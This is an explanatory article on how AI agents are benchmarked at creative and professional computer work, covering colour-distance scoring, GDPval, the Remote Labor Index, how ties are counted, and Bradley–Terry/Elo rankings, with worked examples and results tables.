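Suppose the original photograph has a $\Delta E$ of 10 from a warm, sunlit target. An agent warms it and ends up 2 away from the target. Its closeness is $1 - 2/10 = 0.8$, so it passes. Another agent warms it less and ends up 4 away. That is within the absolute limit, but its closeness is only 0.6, so it fails. An agent that leaves the photograph alone gets 0, and one that cools it and ends up 13 away gets $-0.3$. Overshooting lowers the score as much as undershooting if it leaves the picture equally far from the target.

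The absolute limit matters only for large edits, where the start is more than 16 away from the target. For example, if the start is 20 away, a result that is 4.5 away has a closeness of 0.775 but still fails. The typical task in each program starts between 7.7 and 13.4 away, so closeness usually determines whether a result passes.

### Agents know the tools but miss the amount

Each task comes in three versions. In the first, the agent is given the tools and the exact values and only has to enter them. In the second, it sees the target image and knows which tools to use, but has to work out the values. In the third and hardest, it has only the target image and the full library of tools. The hidden edit and the scoring stay the same, so any drop in score between versions comes from the missing information. This makes the comparison cleaner than the earlier one between different groups of GIMP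 tasks.

Yang and colleagues tested 25 models. All of them did the tasks through the ordinary interface, with mouse and keyboard, and fourteen also did them by writing their edits as short programs. The table shows the two closed commercial models and the open models that did best in the tools-only version.

| Model and way of working | Tools and values given | Tools only | Goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
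| GPT-6.1, programs | 100% | 19.0% | 13.4% |
| GPT-6.1, interface | 89.5% | 32.7% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, programs | 100% | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, interface | 98.8% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, programs | 100% | 10.5% | 2.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, interface | 60.1% | 4.7% | 1.6% |

With programs, every model above a fairly small size passed 99–100% of the tasks when given the values. Without the values, no model passed more than 19% with programs or 33% through the interface. Size did not help much. The largest Qwen3.5 model is about 500 times as big as the smallest, but its tools-only pass rate with programs was only 10.5%, compared with 1.4% for the smallest.

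Pass rates differed widely between applications. In Inkscape, GPT-6.1 passed 65% of the tools-only tasks by writing programs, but only 4–11% in each of the other four applications. Yang and colleagues think this is because effects such as blur and drop shadows on flat drawings are easier to read by eye than the settings of a photo developer or a 3D renderer. Without Inkscape, GPT-6.1's average would fall from 19% to about 7.5%.

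The researchers then gave the agents various kinds of help to find out why they missed the target. The full manual for the application made no significant difference, and reference cards for the tools helped only GPT-6.1, by about seven points. Of the extra information, measurements of how the target differed from the start helped most, raising GPT-6.1 from 17% to 47% and Opus 5.5 from 13% to 34% on a subset of the tasks. The twelve open models rose from 5.7% to 14.9% with these measurements, but gained almost nothing when the same difference was shown as a picture. So the models could often turn a measured difference into settings, but they lacked the ability to read that difference from the images.

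The agents also rarely checked their work. Those that wrote programs could render their edit up to four times and revise it after each look. In the tools-only version, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 stopped after the first render in 99.8% and 100% of runs. When Yang and colleagues forced them to use all four renders, Opus 5.5's pass rate rose from 13% to 30% and GPT-6.1's from 19% to 50%. The open models gained less, rising from 5.6% to 8.2%. Telling GPT-6.1 after each round how far it still was from the target raised its pass rate to 62%.

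GPT-6.1 passes 19% of the tasks when left alone and 50% when the software around it forces a comparison by making it look again. This is useful to anyone building an agent, because a simple change of procedure raises the pass rate without changing the model. The headline figure of 19% fairly measures what the agent does by itself, but it understates what the model can do.

The scores also depend on the pass mark. Lowering the required closeness from 0.75 to 0.60 raises GPT-6.1's tools-only result with programs from 19% to 34%, and raising it to 0.90 cuts the result to 9%. GPT-6.1 stays in first place under every rule that Yang and colleagues tried, and the large drop from the version with values persists, so these two findings are more robust than any particular percentage.

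### Does the distance match what a person sees?

A colour-difference formula is useful here only if its results roughly match people's judgements of whether an edit has reached the target. Yang and colleagues collected 913 edited images, including 241 by agents. A rater saw each edit beside the starting image and the target, without knowing where the edit came from, and decided whether it achieved the target's effect. The metric's result matched the rater's decision 72.5% of the time.

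This agreement is better than chance, but not by a huge margin. The metric passed 33% of the images and the rater passed 38%. Two scorers passing images at random at those rates would agree about 54% of the time.

Most of the disagreement with the rater was near the pass mark. For edits at 75% or 125% of the right strength, agreement was close to chance. It was 82% for images away from the pass mark and 90% for the agents' own work, probably because agents' misses tend to be large enough to judge easily. The pass mark that best matched the rater was a closeness of 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.83), so 0.75 is defensible but imprecise.

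These figures all come from one rater, who is not a professional colourist. The rater also rejected three of the fifteen images that reproduced the target exactly. Some of the disagreement is therefore human error rather than a fault in the metric, but one rater is not enough to measure how much. More raters would help, and it would be particularly useful to know whether professionals would accept the same images.

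### Who chose the target

Part of making a photograph warm and cosy can be measured, even though it sounds like a matter of taste. With a picture of how warm the result should be, an evaluator can measure how far an agent missed and in which direction. *ProSoftArena* suggested, without testing it, that its agents had trouble turning an abstract intention into concrete operations. The results from Yang and colleagues point to a more basic problem, at least for colour and light. Agents that had full command of the tools and could see the desired look usually still adjusted the photograph by the wrong amount.

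But the agent doesn't have to decide what would look good, because it only has to match the target. Even in the goal-only version, the goal is a finished image rather than a client's request. An AI model proposed the ranges and a script drew the target's values at random, without a client or photographer choosing them. The exact amount of warmth is therefore right only because it is in the target. A photograph with 50% more warmth would fail, even though a client might prefer it.

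Yang and colleagues checked whether real edits gave different results by running nine of the open models on 160 edits that darktable users had shared, with their settings, on a forum. The tools-only pass rate was 2.5%, against 2.3% on the generated tasks. Rates that low could hide a real difference, but the models also ranked in a similar order by average closeness. Real edits make the tasks more realistic, but each one still records one person's choice for one photograph.

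The formula also gives its maximum closeness score of 1 to an exact copy of the target, so no agent can score higher by producing something better. This is fine when the task is to match an example, such as giving a set of product photographs the same look as one the client has already approved. It is a serious limitation for creative work, where the client may want something better than the example.

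Preparing several targets and scoring each attempt against the nearest one would reduce the problem. This might work fairly well for a colour edit, since a few versions could cover much of the range between slightly warm and very warm. The benchmark's tasks are all of that type, with one overall change to a single image and no changes to the geometry allowed. A logo is almost entirely geometry, and ten targets would cover a tiny fraction of what the dentist might like.

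The logo also has no target image until a designer draws one. Even then, the dentist will want to know whether the agent's logo is as good as the designer's, and the distance between the two images does not measure that.

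## Comparing an agent's work with a professional's

An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent's logo is as good as a designer's can show both to someone and ask. *ProSoftArena* does roughly this, but it presents a figure and no score. To get a score, an evaluator has to settle whose work to compare with the agent's, who judges, what the judges decide, whether they know which work is the agent's, and how long they look.

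In the children's dental clinic example, the reference deliverable, the finished work that the agent has to match, could be the logo the dentist paid for, a student's attempt, or the best of five designers' entries. The same agent would look much better against the student's attempt. Paid professional work is a sensible choice because somebody found it good enough to buy, but it is still one person's attempt. A second designer given the same brief would sometimes produce a worse logo, so even an agent as good as a typical designer wouldn't match the reference every time.

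The judge could be the dentist, another designer or a stranger with some training. A designer will notice that the smile has sloppy curves that won't print cleanly. The dentist may never see that, but knows what the clinic is supposed to feel like.

The wording of the question also matters. If asked which logo is better, the dentist might pick the designer's but still be happy to use the agent's if it were the only one available. The dentist might also prefer the agent's logo to a poor one from the designer but refuse to pay for either.

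A judge who knows that a machine made one of the logos may look harder for its faults, or forgive them because the machine did better than expected. Hiding who made each logo prevents this, but it also leaves judges without a labelled example of finished work on the brief. Judges can reject a shapeless drawing in a few seconds, but they need longer to open the file and discover that the lettering is a pasted picture that nobody can edit.

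Two benchmarks released within weeks of each other in autumn 2025 differed greatly on most of these points and in their results.

### GDPval: which one is better?

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI built *GDPval* to cover a broad range of paid computer work. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). From each sector, they chose up to five occupations that have the highest total wages and consist mostly of digital tasks. The full benchmark has 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. OpenAI has released 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and the published scores are for those.

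A task goes through these steps:

1. A professional writes a request based on real work from the occupation, attaches the necessary files and supplies a finished deliverable. The professionals had at least four years' experience, and the average was 14.
2. Other experts review the task, five times on average, and it goes through revisions between reviews.
3. Each model attempts the task three times, with the same request and files.
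4. Experts from the same occupation receive the request, the files and the competing deliverables, with no labels to show who made what. They rank the deliverables and explain their choices in writing. Three experts grade each attempt.

Each ranking gives the model a win, a tie or a loss against the professional. The professionals' work took seven hours on average, and a grader spent more than an hour on each comparison. Three graders judge each of a model's three attempts at 220 tasks, so each model needs 1,980 comparisons, or roughly a year of full-time work for one person.

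The comparison was not perfectly blind, because Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but left the content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. An expert who graded enough deliverables could probably learn to recognize the AI-generated ones, even without knowing which company's model had produced them.

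The best model at launch was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues also write that models matched or beat the professionals in "just over half the tasks", but by this figure the professionals won just over half the time. When ties are counted with wins, a second professional of equal ability would score above 50%, because a tie counts for both sides. If one comparison in ten ended in a tie, two evenly matched people would each score 55%.

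The public GDPval leaderboard gives each model two scores, one for wins and one for wins plus ties, according to Epoch AI, which republishes them. Epoch's own chart shows wins alone by default. The 47.6% figure includes ties, so it is comparable only with other scores that include them. The model that earned it is now more than a year old.

The 47.6% pools all 44 occupations, so it is not a score for creative work. Some GDPval tasks involve photos, video, audio or computer-aided design (CAD) files, but the paper's main comparison of the models' visual strengths is about office documents. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. When experts preferred the professional's work to Claude's, the most common reason was that Claude had not followed the instructions.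 GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Laying out a slide well takes design skill, but it is weak evidence that a model could animate an advertisement.

GDPval also leaves out some conditions of ordinary creative work. Its tasks don't involve proprietary software or communication with other people, and each request has to contain all the context. A designer given the dentist's brief would probably start by asking questions, such as where the sign will hang and which logos the dentist already likes. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that finding out what a task requires is often part of the job. In a separate experiment, models did worse when the request contained less context.

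### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for AI developers, built the Remote Labor Index from work that people had already done for money. Mazeika and colleagues advertised on the freelance platform Upwork and bought samples of 550 past projects from 358 freelancers, at an average price of $41. Each sample included the project's brief, input files and finished deliverable. The freelancers had completed an average of 89 jobs each. The final set of 240 projects also includes some from other sources, such as creators whose work the team had found online.

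The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The mean was 28.9 hours because a few projects were very large, some taking more than 100 hours. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, including 3D animation, architecture, and video and audio production. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involved physical work, a team or conversation with the client, or included files that their viewing software could not display.

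The freelancers chose which projects to sell and presumably left out their worst work, so the reference deliverables may be somewhat better than the average freelance job. Some of this selection is useful, though, because a benchmark's references should complete the brief.

The judges are trained workers and subject experts. A judge opens the project in a web viewer that can show dozens of file types, and reads the brief and the input files. The professional's deliverable is labelled as the reference and the agent's as the alternative. The judge then picks one of three verdicts and writes a justification:

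1. The agent's work satisfies the brief less well than the reference, or is of much lower quality, so that a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. The agent's work satisfies the brief as well as the reference, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. The same as 2, and the agent's work is also better overall.

Three people judge each deliverable independently, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that receive a 2 or a 3. This is still a pass/fail score, although people apply the standard. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also have judges compare agents with each other to detect smaller differences.

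The scale has a gap between the first two verdicts. Suppose the dentist would gladly use the agent's logo, although it serves the brief slightly less well than the designer's. The logo is not bad enough for a 1, but it does not fully meet the condition for a 2. Such cases were probably rare in 2025, when most of the agents' work was far from acceptable. They are likely to become more common as agents improve, and then the automation rate will depend on how judges read the scale.

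Mazeika and colleagues tell judges to think like a reasonable client so that their own tastes don't decide the result. This works well for a floor plan, because almost any client wants the walls in the right place and the correct dimensions. But much of a logo designer's job is to satisfy the particular client's taste, and a dentist who commissions a logo could reasonably turn down one that most other clients would accept.

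Judging is much quicker here than on GDPval. Judges have at most 20 minutes for each deliverable and took 11.4 on average. Scoring one agent on all 240 projects takes about 137 hours in total. A judge can reject a deliverable after finding one serious fault, but has to check that nothing important is wrong before accepting it. Twenty minutes was probably enough for most of the work that agents produced in 2025, but it may not be enough to find a hidden fault in a polished 3D model.

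The team also audits every deliverable that the judges marked as successful, which should catch some faults the judges missed. Because the audit covers only successes, it can lower the automation rate but never raise it.

### What went wrong, and where agents already matched people

Manus, from Butterfly Effect, had the highest automation rate at launch, at 2.5%, or six projects. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest, at 0.8%, or two projects. The projects Manus completed successfully were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2% of the total value, so they were cheaper than average.

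Mazeika and colleagues sorted the problems that judges described in about 400 evaluations:

| Problem | Share of agents' deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% |

A deliverable can appear in more than one row. The faults included an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, childlike drawings made of basic shapes, robotic voice-overs, and a house that changed its appearance from one 3D view to the next.

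A script could have caught the eight-second video and most of the files that would not open, so in 2025 the judges spent some of their time on faults that needed no human judgement. But a script would miss most of the faults in the largest group, poor quality, which includes working web games with amateurish graphics.

The agents' few successes were mostly in creative work. Agents matched or beat the professional on several audio projects, such as making sound effects for a retro video game, separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and combining voice-overs with opening and closing music. They also succeeded on some image projects, including advertisements and logos. Outside creative work, they did well at writing reports, collecting data from the web and coding interactive charts.

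These successes show that agents could do such projects, but not that they could do them reliably. The seven agent set-ups in the launch results had only about 27 successes in total, counting a project once for each set-up that completed it.

The logos are still surprising, because *ProSoftArena*'s agents produced incomplete or shapeless ones in the same period. The difference in tools is a likely explanation. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, the agents in the launch tests could call image, speech and video generators. *ProSoftArena*'s agents had to build their logos in Illustrator by clicking and dragging. The briefs and the judging also differed, so the comparison doesn't prove that the tools were responsible. But it fits the suggestion that precise dragging caused much of the trouble, and it means that neither result on its own shows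 whether the models of 2025 could design a logo.

### From six projects to ninety-nine

The automation rate rose slowly at first and then quickly. The last column of this table converts each rate into projects out of 240.

| Reported | Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
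| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

(Mazeika and colleagues write that they use 230 private projects for scoring and have published the other ten. But rates such as 2.08% and 0.83% on the leaderboard correspond to whole projects only out of 240, so the ten public ones apparently count too.)

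The July results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some coverage from that month, including The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, gives Fable 5 a rate of 16.1% instead of the current 15.8%. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects, and the first figure covered only those. The two rates fit 35 successes out of 218 and 38 out of 240, so it looks as if the evaluators later scored the remaining 22 projects and Fable 5 succeeded on three of them.

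The November figures come from *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), which takes them from Anthropic's published comparisons. Fable 5.2 completed 61 more projects than Fable 5 had four months earlier. The record had risen by 32 projects in the roughly eight months before that. Hinchcliffe warns against reading the 41.3% as the share of jobs that AI will eliminate, because it covers a selected set of projects and leaves out much of what employment involves.

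Better models account for only part of the rise. In the July runs, agents had more time, money and software than in the launch runs, and a second agent criticised each draft before the first submitted it. The reference deliverables and the three-point scale stayed the same, so the later agents still had to meet the standard that Manus had mostly missed.

### A ring, an advertisement and a floor plan

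Alongside the July results, the Center for AI Safety published three projects that show professional work next to work by GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. None of the three Fable 5 deliverables would have been acceptable as finished work.

In the first project, a client has an engagement ring with a rectangular, emerald-cut stone and wants the same ring with a marquise cut, which is pointed at both ends. The agent gets a reference photo with a table of specifications and must deliver a 3D model and realistic images in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier AI models. On closer inspection, though, its prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, had a crude, rounded shape that the evaluators considered unprofessional. A jeweller would have to make the ring from the 3D model, so a fault that is hardly visible in the images can still make the work unusable.

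The second brief is for an animated video of about 60 seconds advertising Skyline Tree Services. The agent receives only a recorded voice-over and has to produce flat 2D animation that makes viewers trust the company and explains how it cares for trees. This is the most open-ended of the three briefs, since the agent decides everything that appears on the screen. The newer models' animation was smoother and matched the voice-over better.

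The third brief is for a bathroom redesign. It supplies a scanned property plan, measurements and photos of the site, and requires a clean floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and realistic images of the new room. Of the three AI models, Fable 5 produced the most accurate plan and the most detailed 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom, but had made it with an image generator. Its 3D model was a misshapen mass with no surface textures.

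The bathroom picture shows why judges need to open the working files as well as the finished image. A client who looked only at the picture might accept it, then discover that it doesn't show the room in the 3D model. A time limit makes this mistake more likely, particularly when a project contains many files.

The ring shows how the two questions differ. Judges asked to pick the best of the three agents' rings would probably choose Fable 5's, but it still counts as a failure in the automation rate, like the other two, because a client wouldn't accept it.

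### Why the two benchmarks disagreed

In results available in late 2025, the best AI model matched or beat professionals in nearly half of comparisons on GDPval, while the best agent did so on one project in forty on the Remote Labor Index. The choice of models cannot explain much of the gap, because both benchmarks tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, and none of the three scored above 2.1% on the Remote Labor Index.

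| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Documents, spreadsheets, presentations | Wide mix, with much design, 3D, video and audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Judges | Experts from the same occupation | Trained workers and subject experts |
| Question | Which deliverable is better? | Does it match the reference, and would a client accept it? |
| Professional's work labelled | No | Yes |
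| Average judging time | Over an hour | 11.4 minutes |

The tasks probably account for most of the difference. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as testing kinds of work that many professions share, such as writing and web search, whereas their own benchmark, the Remote Labor Index, consists of whole projects. An agent that writes a good report may not be able to produce a 3D model that a jeweller could use. The launch results fit this explanation, because report writing and data collection were among the few things agents did well on the Remote Labor Index.

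Length is a tempting explanation too, since the freelance projects took about four times as long on average. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped the 2026 results by how long each project had taken the professional, the success rate did not fall on longer projects. If anything, it rose slightly. Transcribing music is quick for a skilled person but still defeated the models, while they finished some digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours. The kind of work seems to matter more than the number of hours. (The launch results could not have shown this, because a handful of successes is too few to reveal any trend.)

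The effect of the question is less obvious. "Would a client accept it?" sounds stricter than "which is better?", but in the simplest case it is more lenient. Let $a$ be the quality of the agent's work, $p$ the quality of the professional's, and $t$ the lowest quality that a client would accept. On GDPval, the agent succeeds when

$$a \ge p$$

If acceptance were the only requirement on the Remote Labor Index, the agent would succeed there when

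$$a \ge t$$

The professional's work is normally acceptable, so its quality $p$ is at least the acceptance threshold $t$. Any agent that reaches $p$ therefore also reaches $t$, and the same deliverables would score at least as high on acceptance as on preference. Suppose the designer's logo deserves 8 out of 10, the agent's deserves 7, and the dentist would accept anything from 6 upwards. The agent loses the comparison, but the dentist would accept its logo. On this reasoning, the Remote Labor Index should have had the higher success rate.

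One reason this doesn't happen is that its judges also check whether the agent satisfied the brief as well as the professional did, which keeps part of GDPval's stricter comparison. Another is that quality isn't really a single number. An expert choosing the better of two deliverables can weigh strengths against faults. If the agent's advertisement has lovely drawings but stops ten seconds before the voice-over ends, the expert may still prefer it to a complete but dull one, even though the company that ordered it can't air it. When judges are asked whether the work is acceptable, a single serious fault can decide the verdict, and there are many places for one to occur in a large creative project.

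Experts can also prefer work that nobody would buy. The GDPval experts decide which deliverable is better, so an agent can win against a weak professional deliverable even if both need another round of revision. This is probably uncommon, because Patwardhan and colleagues recruited their professionals and reviewed the tasks carefully. Even so, a 50% win rate would not show that half of a model's work is ready to use.

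The labels may also have widened the gap. The Remote Labor Index judges knew which deliverable was the professional's, and some may have expected the AI's to be worse. The two benchmarks share no deliverables, so we can't use their scores to measure this effect. It is unlikely to have been the main cause in 2025, because even an unbiased judge would reject an empty file or a video that is missing most of its length. The work of late 2026 is much better, so more verdicts are likely to be close, and the labels could have more influence on those.

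A fairly simple experiment would separate these explanations. Evaluators could remove the labels from the agents' and professionals' work in the Remote Labor Index and ask a new group of judges which is better. If the agents' success rate stayed about the same, the difference between the benchmarks would come mainly from the tasks. Evaluators could also commission a second professional for some of the projects, which would give them a human score to compare with the agents'. A competent freelancer judged against another freelancer's finished work would probably get an automation rate below 100%, but nobody knows what the rate would be.

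The same differences make it unsafe to compare the benchmarks' scores across time. Fable 5.2's 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index is close to the 47.6% that Claude Opus 4.1 got on GDPval a year earlier, but Fable 5.2 was scored on ring designs, animations and floor plans. Its judges also saw the professional's work, labelled as such, and had to decide whether a client would accept the agent's.

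## Turning judgements into scores

A judge who compares an agent's logo with a designer's returns a win, a tie or a loss for the agent. Evaluators need to combine hundreds of these verdicts into a score. The simplest score is the win rate, the share of comparisons that the agent wins, and even that depends on how evaluators count ties.

### Win rates and ties

Suppose two agents each design 100 logos, and judges compare every logo with a professional's. The first agent wins 45 comparisons, ties 5 and loses 50. The second wins 30, ties 40 and loses 30.

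| Ties count as | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 45% | 30% |
| Half-wins | 47.5% | 50% |
| Wins | 50% | 70% |

The first agent is 15 points ahead if ties count as losses and 20 points behind if they count as wins. Counting ties as half-wins is the most neutral choice, because two equally good competitors then always score 50%. But an agent that always ties gets the same 50% as one that wins half its comparisons and loses the rest, and a client who wants dependable work would not treat the two alike. Publishing wins, ties and losses separately shows the difference.

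OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval and GPT-5 scored 38.8%, with ties counted as wins for the models. It also describes GPT-5.2 as outperforming industry professionals. The professionals won the other 29.1% of comparisons, so GPT-5.2 won more often than it lost only if ties made up less than 41.8% of the total. The description is probably right, but the 70.9% score alone doesn't establish it.

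The automation rate also counts ties as wins. This suits its purpose, since a client who would accept the agent's work doesn't need it to be better than the professional's.

### From votes to strengths

A win rate also depends on the opponents. An agent that beats weak rivals 60% of the time may be worse than one that beats strong rivals 45% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, corrects for this by giving each competitor $i$ a strength $s_i$ and predicting

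$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

A competitor twice as strong as another should win two comparisons out of three. Only the ratio matters, so strengths of 2 and 1 give the same prediction as strengths of 200 and 100.

An Elo score, named after the inventor of a chess rating system, is the same strength on a logarithmic scale. If $R_i = 400 \log_{10} s_i$ plus any constant, the formula becomes

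$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

Two agents with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 100 points raises the higher-scoring agent's chance to 64%, 200 points to 76%, and 400 points to 91%, or odds of 10 to 1.

Finding the strengths takes only a little arithmetic when there are few votes. Suppose judges compare logos by three agents, A, B and C, and cast eleven votes. A beats B 3–0, B beats C 3–0, and A beats C 3–2. In total, A has six wins, B has three and C has two. The best-fitting strengths are those at which each agent's expected number of wins equals its actual number, and an evaluator can reach them step by step:

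1. Start with equal strengths. A and C each took part in eight comparisons, so the model expects four wins from each. B took part in six, so it expects three.
2. Multiply each strength by actual wins divided by expected wins. That gives 6/4, 3/3 and 2/4, or a ratio of 3 : 2 : 1.
3. Work out the expected wins again with the new strengths, and repeat until they stop changing.

The strengths of A, B and C converge to a ratio of 4:2:1. With these strengths, A's expected wins are 3 × 4/6 = 2 against B and 5 × 4/5 = 4 against C, for a total of six, which matches its actual number of wins. If B is set at 1,000 on the Elo scale, A scores about 1,120 and C about 880.

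| Pairing | Votes | Actual share for the first agent | Fitted chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3–0 | 100% | 67% |
| B against C | 3–0 | 100% | 67% |
| A against C | 3–2 | 60% | 80% |

The model's predicted totals match the actual totals, but its predictions for the three individual pairings do not match the results. A only narrowly beat C, yet the model makes A a strong favourite over C because A won every comparison with B, and B won every comparison with C. A single scale has to fit all the results at once, so the scores are a compromise between them.

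If C had lost all five comparisons with A, the calculation would never reach a final value, because no finite strength is high enough for an agent that has won every comparison. Some evaluators therefore add regularisation, a small penalty on extreme strengths that pulls the scores closer together.

In chess, a player's Elo rating is updated after every game. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) points out that scores calculated this way depend on the order of the games. A Bradley–Terry fit avoids this by using all the results at once. Both benchmarks below use a Bradley–Terry fit, though they call the result Elo.

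The Bradley–Terry formula leaves no room for ties. The usual workaround, which *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes along with two alternatives, records each tie as half a win for both sides. One of the alternatives, by Rao and Kupper, assumes that judges can't see very small differences. It adds a number $\nu$, at least 1, which is larger when ties are more common:

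$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + \nu s_j}$$

With $\nu = 2$, two equal competitors each win a third of the time and tie the remaining third. If one is four times as strong as the other, it wins 67% of the time, loses 11% and ties 22%.

Both methods treat a draw as evidence that two agents are close in strength, which may be wrong. Two agents can draw because the task was so easy that both did it well, or so hard that neither produced anything usable. In three sets of votes on AI models, 30–40% of the comparisons were draws, and *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) reports that leaving the ratings unchanged after a draw improved predictions of later results by 1–3%. The gain is small, but if draws were informative about strength, ignoring them should have made the predictions worse.

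### The Remote Labor Index on an Elo scale

Mazeika and colleagues base their Elo scores on comparisons between two agents' deliverables. Judges also see the professional's deliverable as an example of successful work. They have up to 30 minutes to decide which agent's deliverable is closer to one that a reasonable client would accept and which has the higher overall quality. They can judge the two equal on either question.

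The first answer decides the comparison unless both agents succeeded, in which case the second does. In 2025 almost every comparison involved a failure, so the scores mostly reflect closeness to acceptance. A dull but complete advertisement can therefore beat a lovely one that stops too soon. Other cases are harder to judge. A judge could reasonably say that a charming logo that misspells the clinic's name is closer to acceptance than a correctly spelled but shapeless one, because the misspelling takes a minute to correct and the shapeless logo needs a new design.

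Mazeika and colleagues compared each pair of agents on at least 10 projects, typically 25. Two judges assessed each comparison, with a third judge added if they disagreed, and a tie counted as half a win. The researchers averaged the results for each pair, added the automation-rate evaluation's comparisons with professionals, and fitted one Bradley–Terry model to all the data. They then shifted the scale so that the professionals scored 1,000.

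The third column below converts each published Elo score into a chance of beating the professional.

| Agent | Elo | Chance implied by Elo | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 509 | 5.6% | 2.5% |
| Grok 4 | 468 | 4.5% | 2.1% |
| ChatGPT agent | 454 | 4.1% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 441 | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5, command line | 436 | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5, computer use | 431 | 3.6% | 0.8% |
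| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 411 | 3.3% | 0.8% |

Manus is 491 points behind the professionals, so the formula gives it a chance of $1/(1 + 10^{491/400})$, or about 5.6%. Its measured rate was less than half that. Part of the difference arises because seven agents and the professionals make 28 pairings, and one score per competitor can't reproduce all their results. Results between agents affect each agent's estimated distance from the professionals, just as B's results affected the distance between A and C in the hand-worked example.

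But this can't be the whole explanation, because in a plain Bradley–Terry fit each competitor's errors cancel out. A's fitted wins were one too few against B and one too many against C. Here, all seven implied chances are too high, so the professionals' errors don't cancel. Ties make the mismatch slightly worse, because the automation rate counts them in full and the Elo calculation counts them as half. Some other step must have pulled the agents' and professionals' ratings closer together. Regularisation would do this, but Mazeika and colleagues don't mention it when describing the fit.

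The automation rate is therefore a better guide than Elo to how often an agent matches a professional. An Elo score calculated from Manus's 2.5% rate alone would be about 364, far below its published 509.

Elo is more useful for comparing the agents with each other. Manus completed four more projects than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could easily be luck. Their Elo scores are 98 points apart, so Manus should win about 64% of comparisons between them. This estimate is better supported because it also uses the projects that both agents failed, where one agent's work was often closer to acceptable.

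The extra evidence behind the Elo scores changes some of the rankings. ChatGPT agent completed only three projects but has the third-highest Elo score. GPT-5's automation rate was twice as high with the command line as with the screen and mouse, but that difference came from two projects. The two setups are only five Elo points apart, so they would be expected to win about equally often against each other.

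This advantage shrinks as agents complete more projects. The Center for AI Safety's July 2026 results included no new Elo scores, and Scale Labs described the Elo method on its leaderboard but listed only automation rates. By then, the automation rates of the three newest agents were far enough apart to rank them without the extra comparisons.

### Computer Agent Arena: votes without a professional

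Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Agent Arena*, used votes to rank 12 computer-use agents on tasks that ordinary users had written. They presented the work at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. A comparison goes like this:

1. A user chooses Windows or the Linux system Ubuntu, picks one of more than 600 prepared desktops or uploads files, and writes a task.
2. The platform selects two agents and gives each its own virtual machine with the same software, settings and starting files. They work at the same time, so a change to a website is likely to affect both.
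3. The user watches the two runs side by side without knowing which agents made them, votes for one or declares a tie, and marks each result as correct, partly correct or wrong.
4. The platform reveals the agents' names.

The agents see only screenshots, can take up to 50 steps, and may ask the user questions. Wang and colleagues collected 3,418 votes from public visitors and paid participants. After removing invalid submissions and the weakest models, they kept 2,201 votes from 1,058 people. About a third were ties, including those where the user thought both agents had done badly. Each tie counted as half a win for each agent.

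The agents date from 2024 and 2025. For five of them, the researchers compared the arena ranking with rankings on OSWorld and two fixed benchmarks of web tasks, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web.

| Agent | Arena Elo | Marked correct | Arena order | OSWorld | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,167 | 52.0% | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,140 | 52.3% | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
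| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1,092 | 49.9% | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Operator | 1,064 | 37.4% | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,023 | 35.8% | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

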